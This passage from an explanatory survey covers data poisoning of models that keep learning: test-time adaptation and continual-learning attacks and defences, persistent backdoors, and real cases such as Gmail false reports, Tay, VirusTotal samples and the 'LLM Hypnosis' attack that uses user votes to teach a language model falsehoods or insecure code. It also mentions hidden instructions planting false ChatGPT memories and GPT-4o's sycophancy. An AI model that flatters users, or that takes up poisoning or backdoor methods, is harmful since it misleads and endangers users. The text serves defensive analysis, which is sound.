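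which has the same form as the running estimate in the mail example. It updates the variance in the same way. The weight $m_t$ of a new image starts at about 0.1 and falls towards 0.005 in Cong and colleagues' settings.

The early images therefore matter most. After ten images, the original training statistics make up only about 45% of the running mean. This helps explain Cong and colleagues' best-known result, in which ten poisoned images lowered a CIFAR-100 network's accuracy on ordinary photos from 76.2% to 41.8%. The attack needed no gradients, because the poisoned images were photos with random noise added.

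Clean images repair the damage by replacing the poison in the running mean. Once $m_t$ has fallen to 0.005, 500 clean images reduce the poison's share of the mean to about 8% of what it was. In a test on blurred photos, Cong and colleagues found that accuracy was 66.2% when 500 poisoned images were followed by 500 clean ones, and 44.4% when the order was reversed. They regard recovery as inevitable after their attack and leave the study of irreversible damage to future work. As in any fully online attack, the attacker can still do harm before the model recovers.

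Test-time training (TTT) lets an attacker influence more of the network, because it updates all the layers that extract features from an image. It updates them by training on a side task, predicting how far an image has been rotated. The attacker alters images to make this task as hard as possible. On blurred photos, 100 poisoned images cut accuracy by about 37 percentage points. Adapting to 5,000 clean images beforehand raised accuracy by 8.5 points, but 100 poisoned images then lowered it by 22.6 points.

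TENT's accuracy fell less when Cong and colleagues poisoned a modest share of the stream, about a fifth. It dropped by 2.9 points on ordinary photos and 11.6 points on photos with altered contrast. Their attacker had much less information than Wu and colleagues' insider. The attacker knew the adaptation method but couldn't see the network's weights or outputs, and designed the poison on a surrogate network with a different architecture.

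### What happens with a less privileged attacker

In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that both earlier studies exaggerated the danger. They object that Wu and colleagues gave the attacker access to the current weights and to other users' images, and that Cong and colleagues sent the poison before ordinary users arrived, although that study also tested other orders. In Su and colleagues' tests, the attacker knows the original network, which may be a public download, but not its weights after it has adapted. The attacker sees only its own images and the network's answers to them, and must attack while other people are using the service.

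Su and colleagues adapted the earlier attacks to these rules and added two of their own, which keep the network's internal values for poisoned images close to those for ordinary images. One makes the network rule out the correct class and remain uncertain among the wrong ones. The other makes it confident of a wrong class and spreads the wrong answers across classes. The next table gives the error rates on other users' CIFAR-10-C images when half of the stream is poisoned.

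| Adaptation method | No attack | Wu and colleagues' attack, adapted | Cong and colleagues' attack, adapted | Stronger of Su and colleagues' attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 33.8% | 73.9% |
| EATA, which skips uncertain images | 18.0% | 18.9% | 23.4% | 45.2% |
| CoTTA, which averages its weights over time | 16.5% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| ROID, which keeps mixing in the original weights | 16.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 19.1% |

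The same network without adaptation had an error rate of 43.8%, so adaptation still helped users under the two earlier attacks. Su and colleagues' own attacks made TENT worse than no adaptation, and EATA slightly worse, but hardly affected CoTTA or ROID. On ImageNet-C, TENT's error rate under the strongest attack was 78.0%, still below the unadapted network's 82.1%.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Wu and colleagues' success rates, which measure how often a specific image gets the label the attacker chose. An adaptation method with a low average error could still give a single customer the wrong answer.

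Hiding the current weights protected the network very little. An attacker can copy the original network and train the copy to reproduce the service's answers. With the attack that makes TENT confident of wrong classes, the error rate was 38.1% when the attacker used only the original network, 54.1% with the trained copy and 56.8% with the true weights. The earlier attacks probably lost more of their effect because the attacker could no longer tailor the poison to particular honest images. In the adapted version of Cong and colleagues' attack, the poison also arrived in separate batches between those of other users, so it couldn't shift an honest batch's mean directly.

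Su and colleagues' assumptions about what an attacker knows are more realistic than their assumptions about how much an attacker sends. Most attackers could not supply anywhere near 50% of the inputs to a busy service. At 10%, their strongest attack raised TENT's error rate from 20.7% to 39.2%, and EATA's from 18.0% to 22.2%. Su and colleagues also let the attacker change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, about ten times the change that Wu and colleagues describe as almost imperceptible. Su and colleagues argue that heavy fog or noise makes the changes harder to see, but this helps an attacker only while the legitimate photos are badly degraded too.

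### Defences and newer attacks

CoTTA and ROID suggest that an operator can keep much of the benefit of adaptation while limiting how far the network moves. Su and colleagues tested several safeguards by adding them to plain entropy minimisation one after another:

| Safeguards | Error with uncertain poison | Error with confident poison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| Skip uncertain images | 35.9% | 46.2% |
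| Also require consistent answers on altered copies of each image | 20.1% | 24.0% |
| Also average the weights over time | 19.8% | 20.2% |

With all three, the error rate is almost what TENT had without an attack. The threshold for skipping images is so strict that, with ten classes, the network has to be about 98% sure of its answer before it learns from an image. The averaged weights move only 0.1% of the way towards the latest ones at each update, so they would need about 700 updates to get halfway to a new position. Slowing adaptation this much also delays the model's response to a sudden change in the weather. The tests used the same two attack objectives throughout, and an attacker who planned for the altered copies might do better.

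Skipping images that the network is uncertain about fails against malicious images that make it confident. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *MedBN* that malicious images tended to have low entropy, meaning the network was confident in its predictions for them. When 20% of a batch was malicious, malicious images still made up at least 15% of what remained after filtering.

Park and colleagues instead replace the batch mean with the median. They prove that a single malicious value can move the mean by any amount, while the median stays within the range of the honest values as long as the attacker controls less than half of the batch. In the example with nine honest values and two malicious values of 33, the median is 1, so the values 2, 3 and 4 remain positive after normalisation. The proof assumes the attacker can choose any number, but a real image can produce only a limited range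 of internal values.

Even with the median, the attacker can still influence the scale, because Park and colleagues' method, MedBN, averages the squared distances from the median. In the example, the honest value of 4 therefore normalises to about 0.22 instead of 1.55. Park and colleagues also tried using a median for the spread, which gave strong protection but reduced accuracy too much, so they kept the average. Across three datasets, seven adaptation methods and four kinds of attack, MedBN was more robust than the defences they compared it with.

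Wu and colleagues had tried blending the statistics from training with those of the current batch,

$$\bar\mu=\tau\mu_{\text{train}}+(1-\tau)\mu_{\text{batch}}.$$

With $\tau=0.6$ and a training mean of 0, the poisoned mean of 6 in the example falls to 2.4. On ImageNet-C, they combined this blend with a network whose original training included adversarial examples. Their attack then succeeded only about 20% of the time when 10% of the batch was malicious. Raising $\tau$ further lowered accuracy on damaged photos. Cong and colleagues also found that adversarial training stopped their poisoning attack, but it lowered accuracy and made each pass through the training data take about 13 times as long. JPEG compression and other simple ways of cleaning the images didn't work.

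Some newer attacks need less information or are harder to detect. *R.I.P* (2024) describes an attacker who can only send images to the network and see its predictions. The attacker collects misclassified images of one class and sends them repeatedly. The attacker doesn't need to supply false labels, because the network adapts using its own wrong predictions, which reinforces its mistakes. The aim is to make the network collapse.

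*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack designed to make the network mislabel only images with a chosen trigger. Earlier targeted attacks tended to mislabel similar images too, so one label suddenly became very common, and an operator could notice that without knowing any correct labels. The new attack penalises changes in the network's predictions for images without the trigger. This penalty conflicted with the goal of making the trigger work in 99.9% of the optimisation steps, so the method gives priority to the trigger. Nguyen and Nguyen report a success rate of about 90%, with overall predictions close to normal, and say that the attack withstands existing defences.

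This attacker knows the model's original weights but not the adaptation method or other users' images. It must also have its own images in the victim's batch. An ordinary backdoor stays in the weights until a trigger activates it, but this attacker has to keep sending images for as long as the trigger is meant to work. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends test-time poisoning to federated learning, where each client adapts a model to its own data.

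### Making a network forget

In continual learning, the risk of losing old skills exists even without an attacker. A network that learns to recognise vehicles and then trains only on animals changes weights it needed for vehicles. Researchers call the loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered before:

$$L_{\text{new}}(w)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,(w_i-w_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

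Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, $w_i^{\text{old}}$ is the value of weight $i$ after the earlier tasks, and $\lambda_i$ measures how important that weight was for those tasks.

Suppose a model has a single weight, whose ideal value is 0 for the old task and 1 for the new task, and the loss on each task is the squared distance from that task's ideal value. With $\lambda=3$, training settles at 0.25, close to the old value. If an attacker poisons the new data so that the ideal value appears to be 4, training settles at 1 instead. The loss on the old task rises from 0.06 to 1, while the loss on the new task's clean data falls from 0.56 to zero. An operator who tested only the new task would see an unusually good result and miss the damage to the old one.

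*BrainWash* (2023) presents an attack with this aim against methods that use such penalties. The attacker has the trained network and the clean data for the latest task, but not the data from earlier tasks. The attacker uses the network to reconstruct approximate examples of the earlier data, then searches for changes to the latest data that would most reduce performance on the earlier tasks. A "reckless" attacker ignores accuracy on the latest task, while a "cautious" one tries to keep it high. The attack reduced performance on earlier tasks in tests with five continual learning methods and three datasets. The attacker didn't know which method the operator used, but did need access to the trained network, which many outsiders wouldn't have.

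*PACOL* (2023) targets one task that the model learned earlier. The model's error rate on that task increased with the share of poisoned data, and the attack worked best when the attacker knew the model. Flipping labels typically did even more damage but was easier to detect. All the continual learning algorithms tested were vulnerable. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) also considers poisoned data that takes effect in later rounds of training, and notes that developers often collect new data from internet sources of doubtful credibility.

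### Does later training erase a trigger?

Forgetting can also weaken an attack. Unlike a poisoned word weight in the linear spam filter, a trigger's effect on a neural network can fade even if the trigger never appears again, because later training changes many of the weights it depends on. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) found that existing backdoors were ineffective in continual learning for this reason. This agrees with the earlier finding that repeated fine-tuning makes backdoors fade.

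The paper then presents two attacks designed to last. The Latent Task Backdoor plants the trigger during a single task, in the parts of the network that change least afterwards. The attack exploits the remedy for forgetting, because a penalty that keeps important weights from changing can also preserve a trigger stored in them. The Blind Task Backdoor subtly changes how the program calculates the loss in each task. According to the paper, this doesn't require control of the training process, but a spammer who can only supply data couldn't do it.

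Both attacks remained effective as the network learned further tasks, and this held for several kinds of trigger and several learning algorithms. They also evaded two existing defences. An operator therefore can't assume that routine updates will remove a trigger, although updates may remove one that wasn't designed to survive them.

Retraining can also introduce the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) studies network-intrusion and Android-malware detectors that operators retrain to follow drift. A drift detector may select poisoned programs for retraining because they look new. The paper's main example is a clean-label backdoor planted in harmless programs, like the one Yang and colleagues tested.

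Yudin and colleagues assume that the model already contains a backdoor and look for inputs that use it. They add noise of different strengths to each input and measure how much the model's malware score changes, as a percentage:

$$100\times\left|\frac{\bar s_M-\bar s_0}{\bar s_0}\right|.$$

Here $\bar s_0$ is the score without noise and $\bar s_M$ is the average score with noise of strength $M$. Suppose malware with a trigger scores −4, which counts as harmless, and noise breaks the trigger, which raises the average to +2, a change of 150%. An unfamiliar but legitimate program whose score goes from −4 to −3 changes by only 25%.

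They call their results preliminary but report that the measure gives strong signals for separating poisoned inputs from drift. CADE, the drift detector that relies on distances from known classes, was less accurate at identifying the poisoned inputs. Because the formula measures relative change, an unpoisoned program whose score moves from 0.1 to 0.3 already shows a change of 200%. Models are often unsure about drifted programs, so an operator would have to check that these don't cause false alarms. The noise must also be strong enough to disrupt the trigger but not so strong that it changes every program's score.

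### Artificial damage and real drift

The image streams in these studies are much simpler than real drift. Researchers used a program to add fog, blur or noise to standard labelled photos. Su and colleagues applied different kinds of damage one after another at the highest severity, while Wu and colleagues used medium severity. All of this is virtual drift, because the damage changes the images but not their correct labels.

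Test-time adaptation uses no labels, so it cannot learn that the correct answer for an input has changed. Suppose a spam filter uses TENT, which updates a model to make its predictions more certain, and messages about undelivered parcels change from mostly genuine to mostly scams. If the filter gives such a message a 90% probability of being legitimate, TENT would tend to raise that probability. An attacker sending parcel scams might therefore not need to poison the data. Continual learning can follow the change because it uses labels, but the attacker may be able to corrupt the labels.

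The order of the data also affects how quickly a network recovers. In Cong and colleagues' recovery tests, the unattacked images had the same kind of damage as the images used to measure accuracy. When they adapted a network to one kind of damage and tested it on another, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. If the weather changes just after an attack, the network may therefore recover more slowly on unattacked images than the tests suggest.

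Continual learning experiments usually divide the data into separate tasks, so the data changes suddenly and the operator knows when this happens. If the data drifts gradually instead, old examples keep arriving. They could help protect the earlier skills that BrainWash targets, but if some of them contain a trigger, they could also keep the model responding to it.

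## Have products that learn from their users been attacked?

Researchers staged nearly all the attacks described so far, so they knew how much poisoned data they had sent and could compare the result with a clean model. When someone attacks a real product, outsiders rarely learn how much poisoned data was sent or how a clean model would have behaved. A public account may show that the product received hostile data but not that its model learned anything from it.

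| Case | Who reported it | Evidence that a model changed | Amount of hostile data | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail's spam filter, 2017–18 | A Google researcher | None given | "Massive", no figure | Not explained |
| CNN's app ratings, 2017 | The same researcher | None given | Thousands of ratings | Not explained |
| Microsoft's Tay chatbot, 2016 | Microsoft | Offensive output, which repetition may partly explain | No figure | The output was public |
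| Ransomware samples on VirusTotal, 2020 | McAfee | Vendors labelled broken files as ransomware | "Many" samples, no figure | An unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family |
| Doctored files sent to antivirus firms, up to 2013 | Executives of the affected firms | Products blocked clean files, perhaps without a learned model | Thousands of files at Microsoft | Customers complained |

### False reports to Gmail

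Gmail's filter is the case closest to the spam filter in the earlier examples. Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to mislead it. He counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

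These reports falsely label spam as legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues left such labels out of their attacks on SpamBayes but thought they might do more harm. Anyone with a Gmail account that receives the spam can supply them by pressing "not spam".

Bursztein doesn't give the number of reports, their share of the training data or any change in the filter's accuracy. His account is therefore good evidence that spammers try to poison a deployed filter, but it doesn't show whether they have ever succeeded.

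He does describe defences that would make success harder. One is to give each further report from the same user less weight. Suppose a user's $k$-th report counts $1/k$ as much as the first. Then 200 reports from one account count as

$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\cdots+\tfrac1{200}\approx 5.9$$

reports. A spammer with 1,000 accounts could send 200,000 reports, but they would have the weight of about 5,900. As with any limit per account, this works only if accounts are hard to get, and Bursztein notes that criminals routinely buy them on underground forums.

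He also recommends two checks before release. Engineers can run the new classifier on live traffic without acting on its answers, and compare them with the current version's. They can also require it to classify a curated set of attacks and normal content correctly. Both checks should catch a broad shift caused by mass reports. A change that affects one sender would barely show in the first check, and the second would miss it unless the curated set included that sender. Engineers also need to update the curated set as the mail changes. Gmail combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so misleading one component may not be enough to get spam delivered.

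### Ratings and rankings

Attackers can also use false feedback against legitimate content, as the competitor did with its reports in the mail example. Bursztein describes a 2017 campaign in which users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores. He also reproduces a black-market post about using Google to sabotage a competitor.

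The effect of such a campaign depends on how the store combines the ratings. Suppose an app has 100,000 ratings averaging 4.5 stars, and attackers add 5,000 one-star ratings. The overall average falls only to 4.33. If the store instead averages the latest 10,000 ratings and half of them come from the attackers, the score falls to 2.75. But both averages are fixed formulas, and Bursztein doesn't say whether either store fed the ratings into a learned model. The CNN case shows coordinated manipulation of a ranking's inputs, which is weaker evidence of an attack on a learning system than a corrupted recommender would be.

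Attackers can also exploit the penalties operators impose for manipulation. Bursztein has seen attackers buy fake likes for other people's legitimate content, either to cover their own tracks or to get innocent users penalised. If a video service demoted every video with fake likes, a rival could get a video demoted by buying fake likes for it. He therefore advises operators to assess whether feedback is authentic and combine it with other signals before penalising anyone.

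### Did Tay learn or repeat?

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter, on 23 March 2016. According to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, a coordinated campaign encouraged people to send Tay abusive messages, and Tay began to send similar abuse to other users. ATLAS classifies this as poisoning. Microsoft suspended Tay within 16 hours of its release, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

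Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability in Tay. According to PCWorld, the company's statement didn't explain how the attack worked, but many people believed that users had exploited the command "repeat after me". On that theory, Tay would repeat the user's phrase and add it to its vocabulary.

Repeating an insult on command and learning to produce insults are different failures. A reply can be written as $g(\theta_t,x_t)$, where $\theta_t$ is the model and $x_t$ is the message it answers. A user who orders Tay to repeat an insult controls $x_t$, and the insult appears even if $\theta_t$ never changes. Poisoning changes $\theta_t$, so someone who later sends a harmless message gets the insult too. To separate the two, an investigator would need to remove every tweet Tay posted in response to a repeat command and see how much abuse was left.

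Tay's publicity doesn't establish whether chats changed the model that all its users shared. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Tay's website as promising that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, so the experience could be more personalised. A bot can personalise its replies by storing notes about each user, without changing the shared model. ChatGPT's memory feature works this way. MITRE ATLAS records a demonstration in which a researcher used instructions hidden in a shared document to plant false facts in a user's ChatGPT memory. The facts persisted across that user's later conversations, but other users had separate memories.

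Observers also disagreed about how much of Tay's output came from learning. Some saw its nearly identical replies on one controversy as a sign that Microsoft was editing the tweets, according to Wikipedia, and the technology site Gizmodo wrote that Tay seemed hard-wired on that subject. Either way, the attackers achieved the aim of an availability attack, because Microsoft took Tay offline.

### Poisoned samples and borrowed verdicts

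Antivirus companies learn from files that anyone can submit. Many of these files pass through VirusTotal, a Google service that collects suspicious files and security companies' verdicts on them, and shares both with the industry. In a case that MITRE ATLAS dates to 2020, researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports of one ransomware family and found that someone had uploaded many samples to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples had identical compile times, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. Someone had used metame, a program that rewrites code automatically, to turn one original file into many variants.

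Some of the variants didn't run. Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, a copy of MITRE's original entry, goes further, reporting that most of them wouldn't run, that several vendors began to classify them as the ransomware family anyway, and that the samples poisoned the dataset that machine learning models use. The entry doesn't provide enough support for the last claim. A vendor may have matched the files against a fixed signature, which wouldn't require a model to learn anything. The label was also close to correct, since the variants came from real ransomware. Demonstrating poisoning would require showing that a model trained with the variants made more mistakes on other files than one trained without them. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a separate database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats MITRE's description almost word for word and credits the same McAfee team,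 so both databases record the same observation.

An older case has much better evidence of harm. iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, a Reuters story from August 2015, describes how someone doctored files to make antivirus products block clean software. The attacker took a common legitimate file, inserted malicious code and submitted the result. A security company correctly flagged the doctored file, but its product also flagged the original because the two looked so alike.

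In March 2013, many Microsoft customers called to complain that the company's antivirus program had quarantined printer software. Dennis Batchelder, who led Microsoft's malware research, took about six hours to trace the problem to a doctored copy of the software. Over the following months his team found hundreds of altered files, and eventually thousands. AVG, another antivirus company, received such files in about four waves a year for roughly four years. The waves stopped after AVG built special filters and improved its detection engine.

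The culprit remains unknown. Two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab, the Russian antivirus company, told Reuters that the company had run a secret campaign against its rivals. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false", and Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident. Kaspersky also said that in November 2012 an unknown party had tricked Kaspersky's own product into flagging files from the Steam gaming platform and two internet companies.

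The companies made such attacks easier by copying each other's verdicts. In an experiment that Kaspersky publicised in 2010, VirusTotal received ten harmless files that Kaspersky had marked as malicious, and within a week and a half as many as 14 other companies had declared all ten dangerous. iTnews reports that Kaspersky created the files, but Krebs on Security (2015) reports that a German computer magazine did. The head of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, told Krebs that both firms had tried ways of exposing vendors that blindly accepted rivals' findings.

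Deployed products changed their behaviour in these cases, and this harmed customers. The accounts don't show that the products used machine learning to reach the wrong verdicts. But a model trained on other companies' verdicts would have the same weakness, because their mistakes would become its training labels.

### From one user's votes to everyone's model

Chatbots commonly let users rate an answer with a thumbs up or down, and companies may use these votes in later training. Because all users share the resulting model, one user's vote can affect the answers others get. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested in *LLM Hypnosis* whether someone with only an ordinary account could use these votes to teach a language model a falsehood.

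Users can vote on the model's answers but can't write them, so an attacker first has to get the model to produce the false statement. To make the model claim that an invented animal called a wag exists, the attacker asks it to flip a coin and say that a wag is an animal from the African jungle if it lands heads, or that no such species exists if it lands tails. The attacker votes for the first answer and against the second. When the provider next trains on users' votes, the model becomes more likely to give the false answer, and the attacker hopes it will do so even when nobody mentions a coin.

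The coin flip makes each attempt count for more. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability $p$. The attacker gets to vote for it in a fraction $p$ of attempts. Each of those votes pushes the model by an amount proportional to $1-p$, because an answer the model would give anyway leaves little to reinforce. The expected push per attempt is therefore proportional to

$$p(1-p),$$

which is largest at $p=0.5$. It is about 25 times as large there as at $p=0.01$.

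The main training method in the tests, KTO, learns from single votes. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, it tries to minimise

$$1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,(r-z_0)\big),\qquad r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $f$ is +1 for a vote in favour and −1 for a vote against, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The ratio is the answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original one. The term $z_0$ measures how far the model's answers have moved overall, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method reacts. No term in the formula depends on whether the answer is true. With $\beta=0.1$ and $z_0=0$, doubling the probability of an answer that a user liked lowers its loss from 0.5 to about 0.483.

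Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on a mixture of poisoned examples and ordinary feedback from a public dataset. The table gives the share of tests in which the model chose or produced what the attacker wanted.

| What the attacker taught | Poisoned examples | Type of test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, coin flip only | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 5% | 51% |
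| Invented animal, coin flip and question | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 5% | 65% |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 34% | 80.7% |
| False financial news | 100 of 10,100 | Multiple choice | 34% | 73% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | – | 60% |
| False facts | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open-ended | – | 16% |

The questions about the animal had two options, so a model that picked at random would score 50%. The 51% in the first row may therefore mean the attack made the model stop favoring the right answer without making it favor the wrong one. The 65% in the second row, where the attacker added "What is a wag?" to the prompt, is better evidence that the model learned the falsehood.

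The attack on facts mostly failed on open-ended questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers. Reaching a 16% success rate took 5,000 poisoned examples, in a test that Hillel and colleagues call preliminary. Training the model to write insecure code was much easier. The attacker wanted programs that don't check a website's security certificate. The model could already write such code, so training only had to make it more common.

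The fourth row seems to conflict with the earlier limits based on traffic share, because only 1% of the feedback raised the false news from 34% to 73%. The difference is probably due to the subject of the honest data. Every honest verdict in the mail example concerned the same company and pulled $\theta$ back. Most of the ordinary feedback in this experiment concerned other subjects, and Hillel and colleagues suggest that it therefore did little to cancel the poison. They conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. A real service would also receive honest votes on true answers about a popular subject, such as the stock market, but it might receive none about an obscure person or a small company. The experiment included hardly any such votes.

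### How far the experiment is from a real service

The first step of the attack works on a commercial model. When Hillel and colleagues gave GPT-5 their coin-flip prompts, it produced the false statement 43% of the time. But they simulated the votes in their experiments and didn't train GPT-5 on any. They say that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate and that they contacted major providers about the problem.

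One person could cast 200 votes in a day, but a provider could easily notice 200 prompts about coins and wags from one account. Under the weighting rule in the Gmail example, those votes would count as about six. An attacker could spread them over many accounts and vary the wording, which Hillel and colleagues found didn't weaken the attack. The tests also used at most 10,000 ordinary examples. A provider that trained on a million would dilute 100 poisoned examples a hundred times more, and the experiments don't show that the attack would still work.

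The effect also depends on the training method. With DPO, a common alternative that learns from pairs of answers, the reported effect was 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but the multiple-choice figure is far below the 51% and 65% that KTO produced with the same amount of poison. A provider's choice of method could therefore determine whether a few hundred votes have any practical effect.

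General tests would reveal little about the attack, since the models' scores on a short exam covering many school and university subjects stayed about the same afterward. A provider would have to test the poisoned subject itself, and can't know in advance which subject an attacker will choose.

Users' votes can change a production model even when nobody is attacking it. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's April 2025 disclosure about sycophancy in GPT-4o, its tendency to flatter and agree with users, as an example of the risks of learning from feedback. Cursor also trains its coding models on which suggestions users accept. Users' feedback therefore does affect shared models in real products, but neither case shows that a small group can steer a model towards a chosen falsehood.

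### Rare, unsuccessful or unreported?

The list may be so short because attackers seldom try to poison models, or fail when they do. MITRE ATLAS offers some support for this. Of the first 50 case studies in its July 2026 edition, 35 are exercises by researchers and 15 are real incidents. Only two of the incidents, Tay and VirusTotal, involve data that a model may have learned from. In the others, criminals mostly used simpler methods, such as fake faces to pass identity checks or stolen passwords to run language models at someone else's expense. The five incidents from 2025 include malware hidden in model files and destructive instructions slipped into an Amazon coding assistant. None of the five required changing what a model had learned. Two people in China collected $77 million by fooling a tax office's facial recognition, and attackers who can do that have little reason to spend weeks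 corrupting training data.

There is also some evidence that defences work. The doctored files stopped reaching AVG after it added filters, and security executives told Reuters in 2015 that false alarms had become much less of a problem. Bursztein describes the Gmail campaigns as attempts and reports no damage.

However, his account makes it unlikely that attacks are rare, at least against large services. He writes that Google sees them regularly, and he counted four within a few months. Those 50 case studies include neither these four attacks nor the doctored antivirus files, so the number of catalogue entries is a poor guide to how often attacks happen. Two recorded attacks would imply about four in total if half of all attacks are noticed and published, but about 200 if only 1% are. Nobody has measured that proportion for products that learn from their users.

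Operators can miss an attack. Microsoft learned of the doctored printer file from its customers, and only then found thousands of others. Security executives told Reuters that the damage was hard to assess because false alarms have many causes and companies often catch an incident after it has affected only a few customers. Concept drift creates the same difficulty for a learned model, since an operator who sees accuracy fall may blame a change in the data and retrain. Kumar and colleagues' interviews suggest that many organisations lack the tools to detect such attacks.

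Nearly all the recorded cases were conspicuous. Spammers sent reports in bulk, Tay insulted people in public, and someone uploaded a burst of files with identical compile times. Targeted attacks, such as one on a single rival's mail, are harder to notice, so they are less likely to be recorded. Their absence is therefore weak evidence that they don't occur.

Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about the attacks they notice. Bursztein advises operators to reveal as little as possible to people who probe their systems, and he keeps some of Gmail's techniques secret. A company that published the size of a failed campaign would help the next attacker judge how much more was needed. Reuters published the antivirus executives' accounts about two years after the last wave of doctored files, although word had already spread within the industry.

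The evidence that attacks go unnoticed or unpublished is stronger than the evidence that they are rare, but it doesn't show that many succeed. Large operators could reduce this uncertainty without revealing their defences. Bursztein recommends comparing each new model with the previous one before release. Operators that do this could publish how often they rejected a version because of hostile feedback, once the figure is too old to help an attacker.
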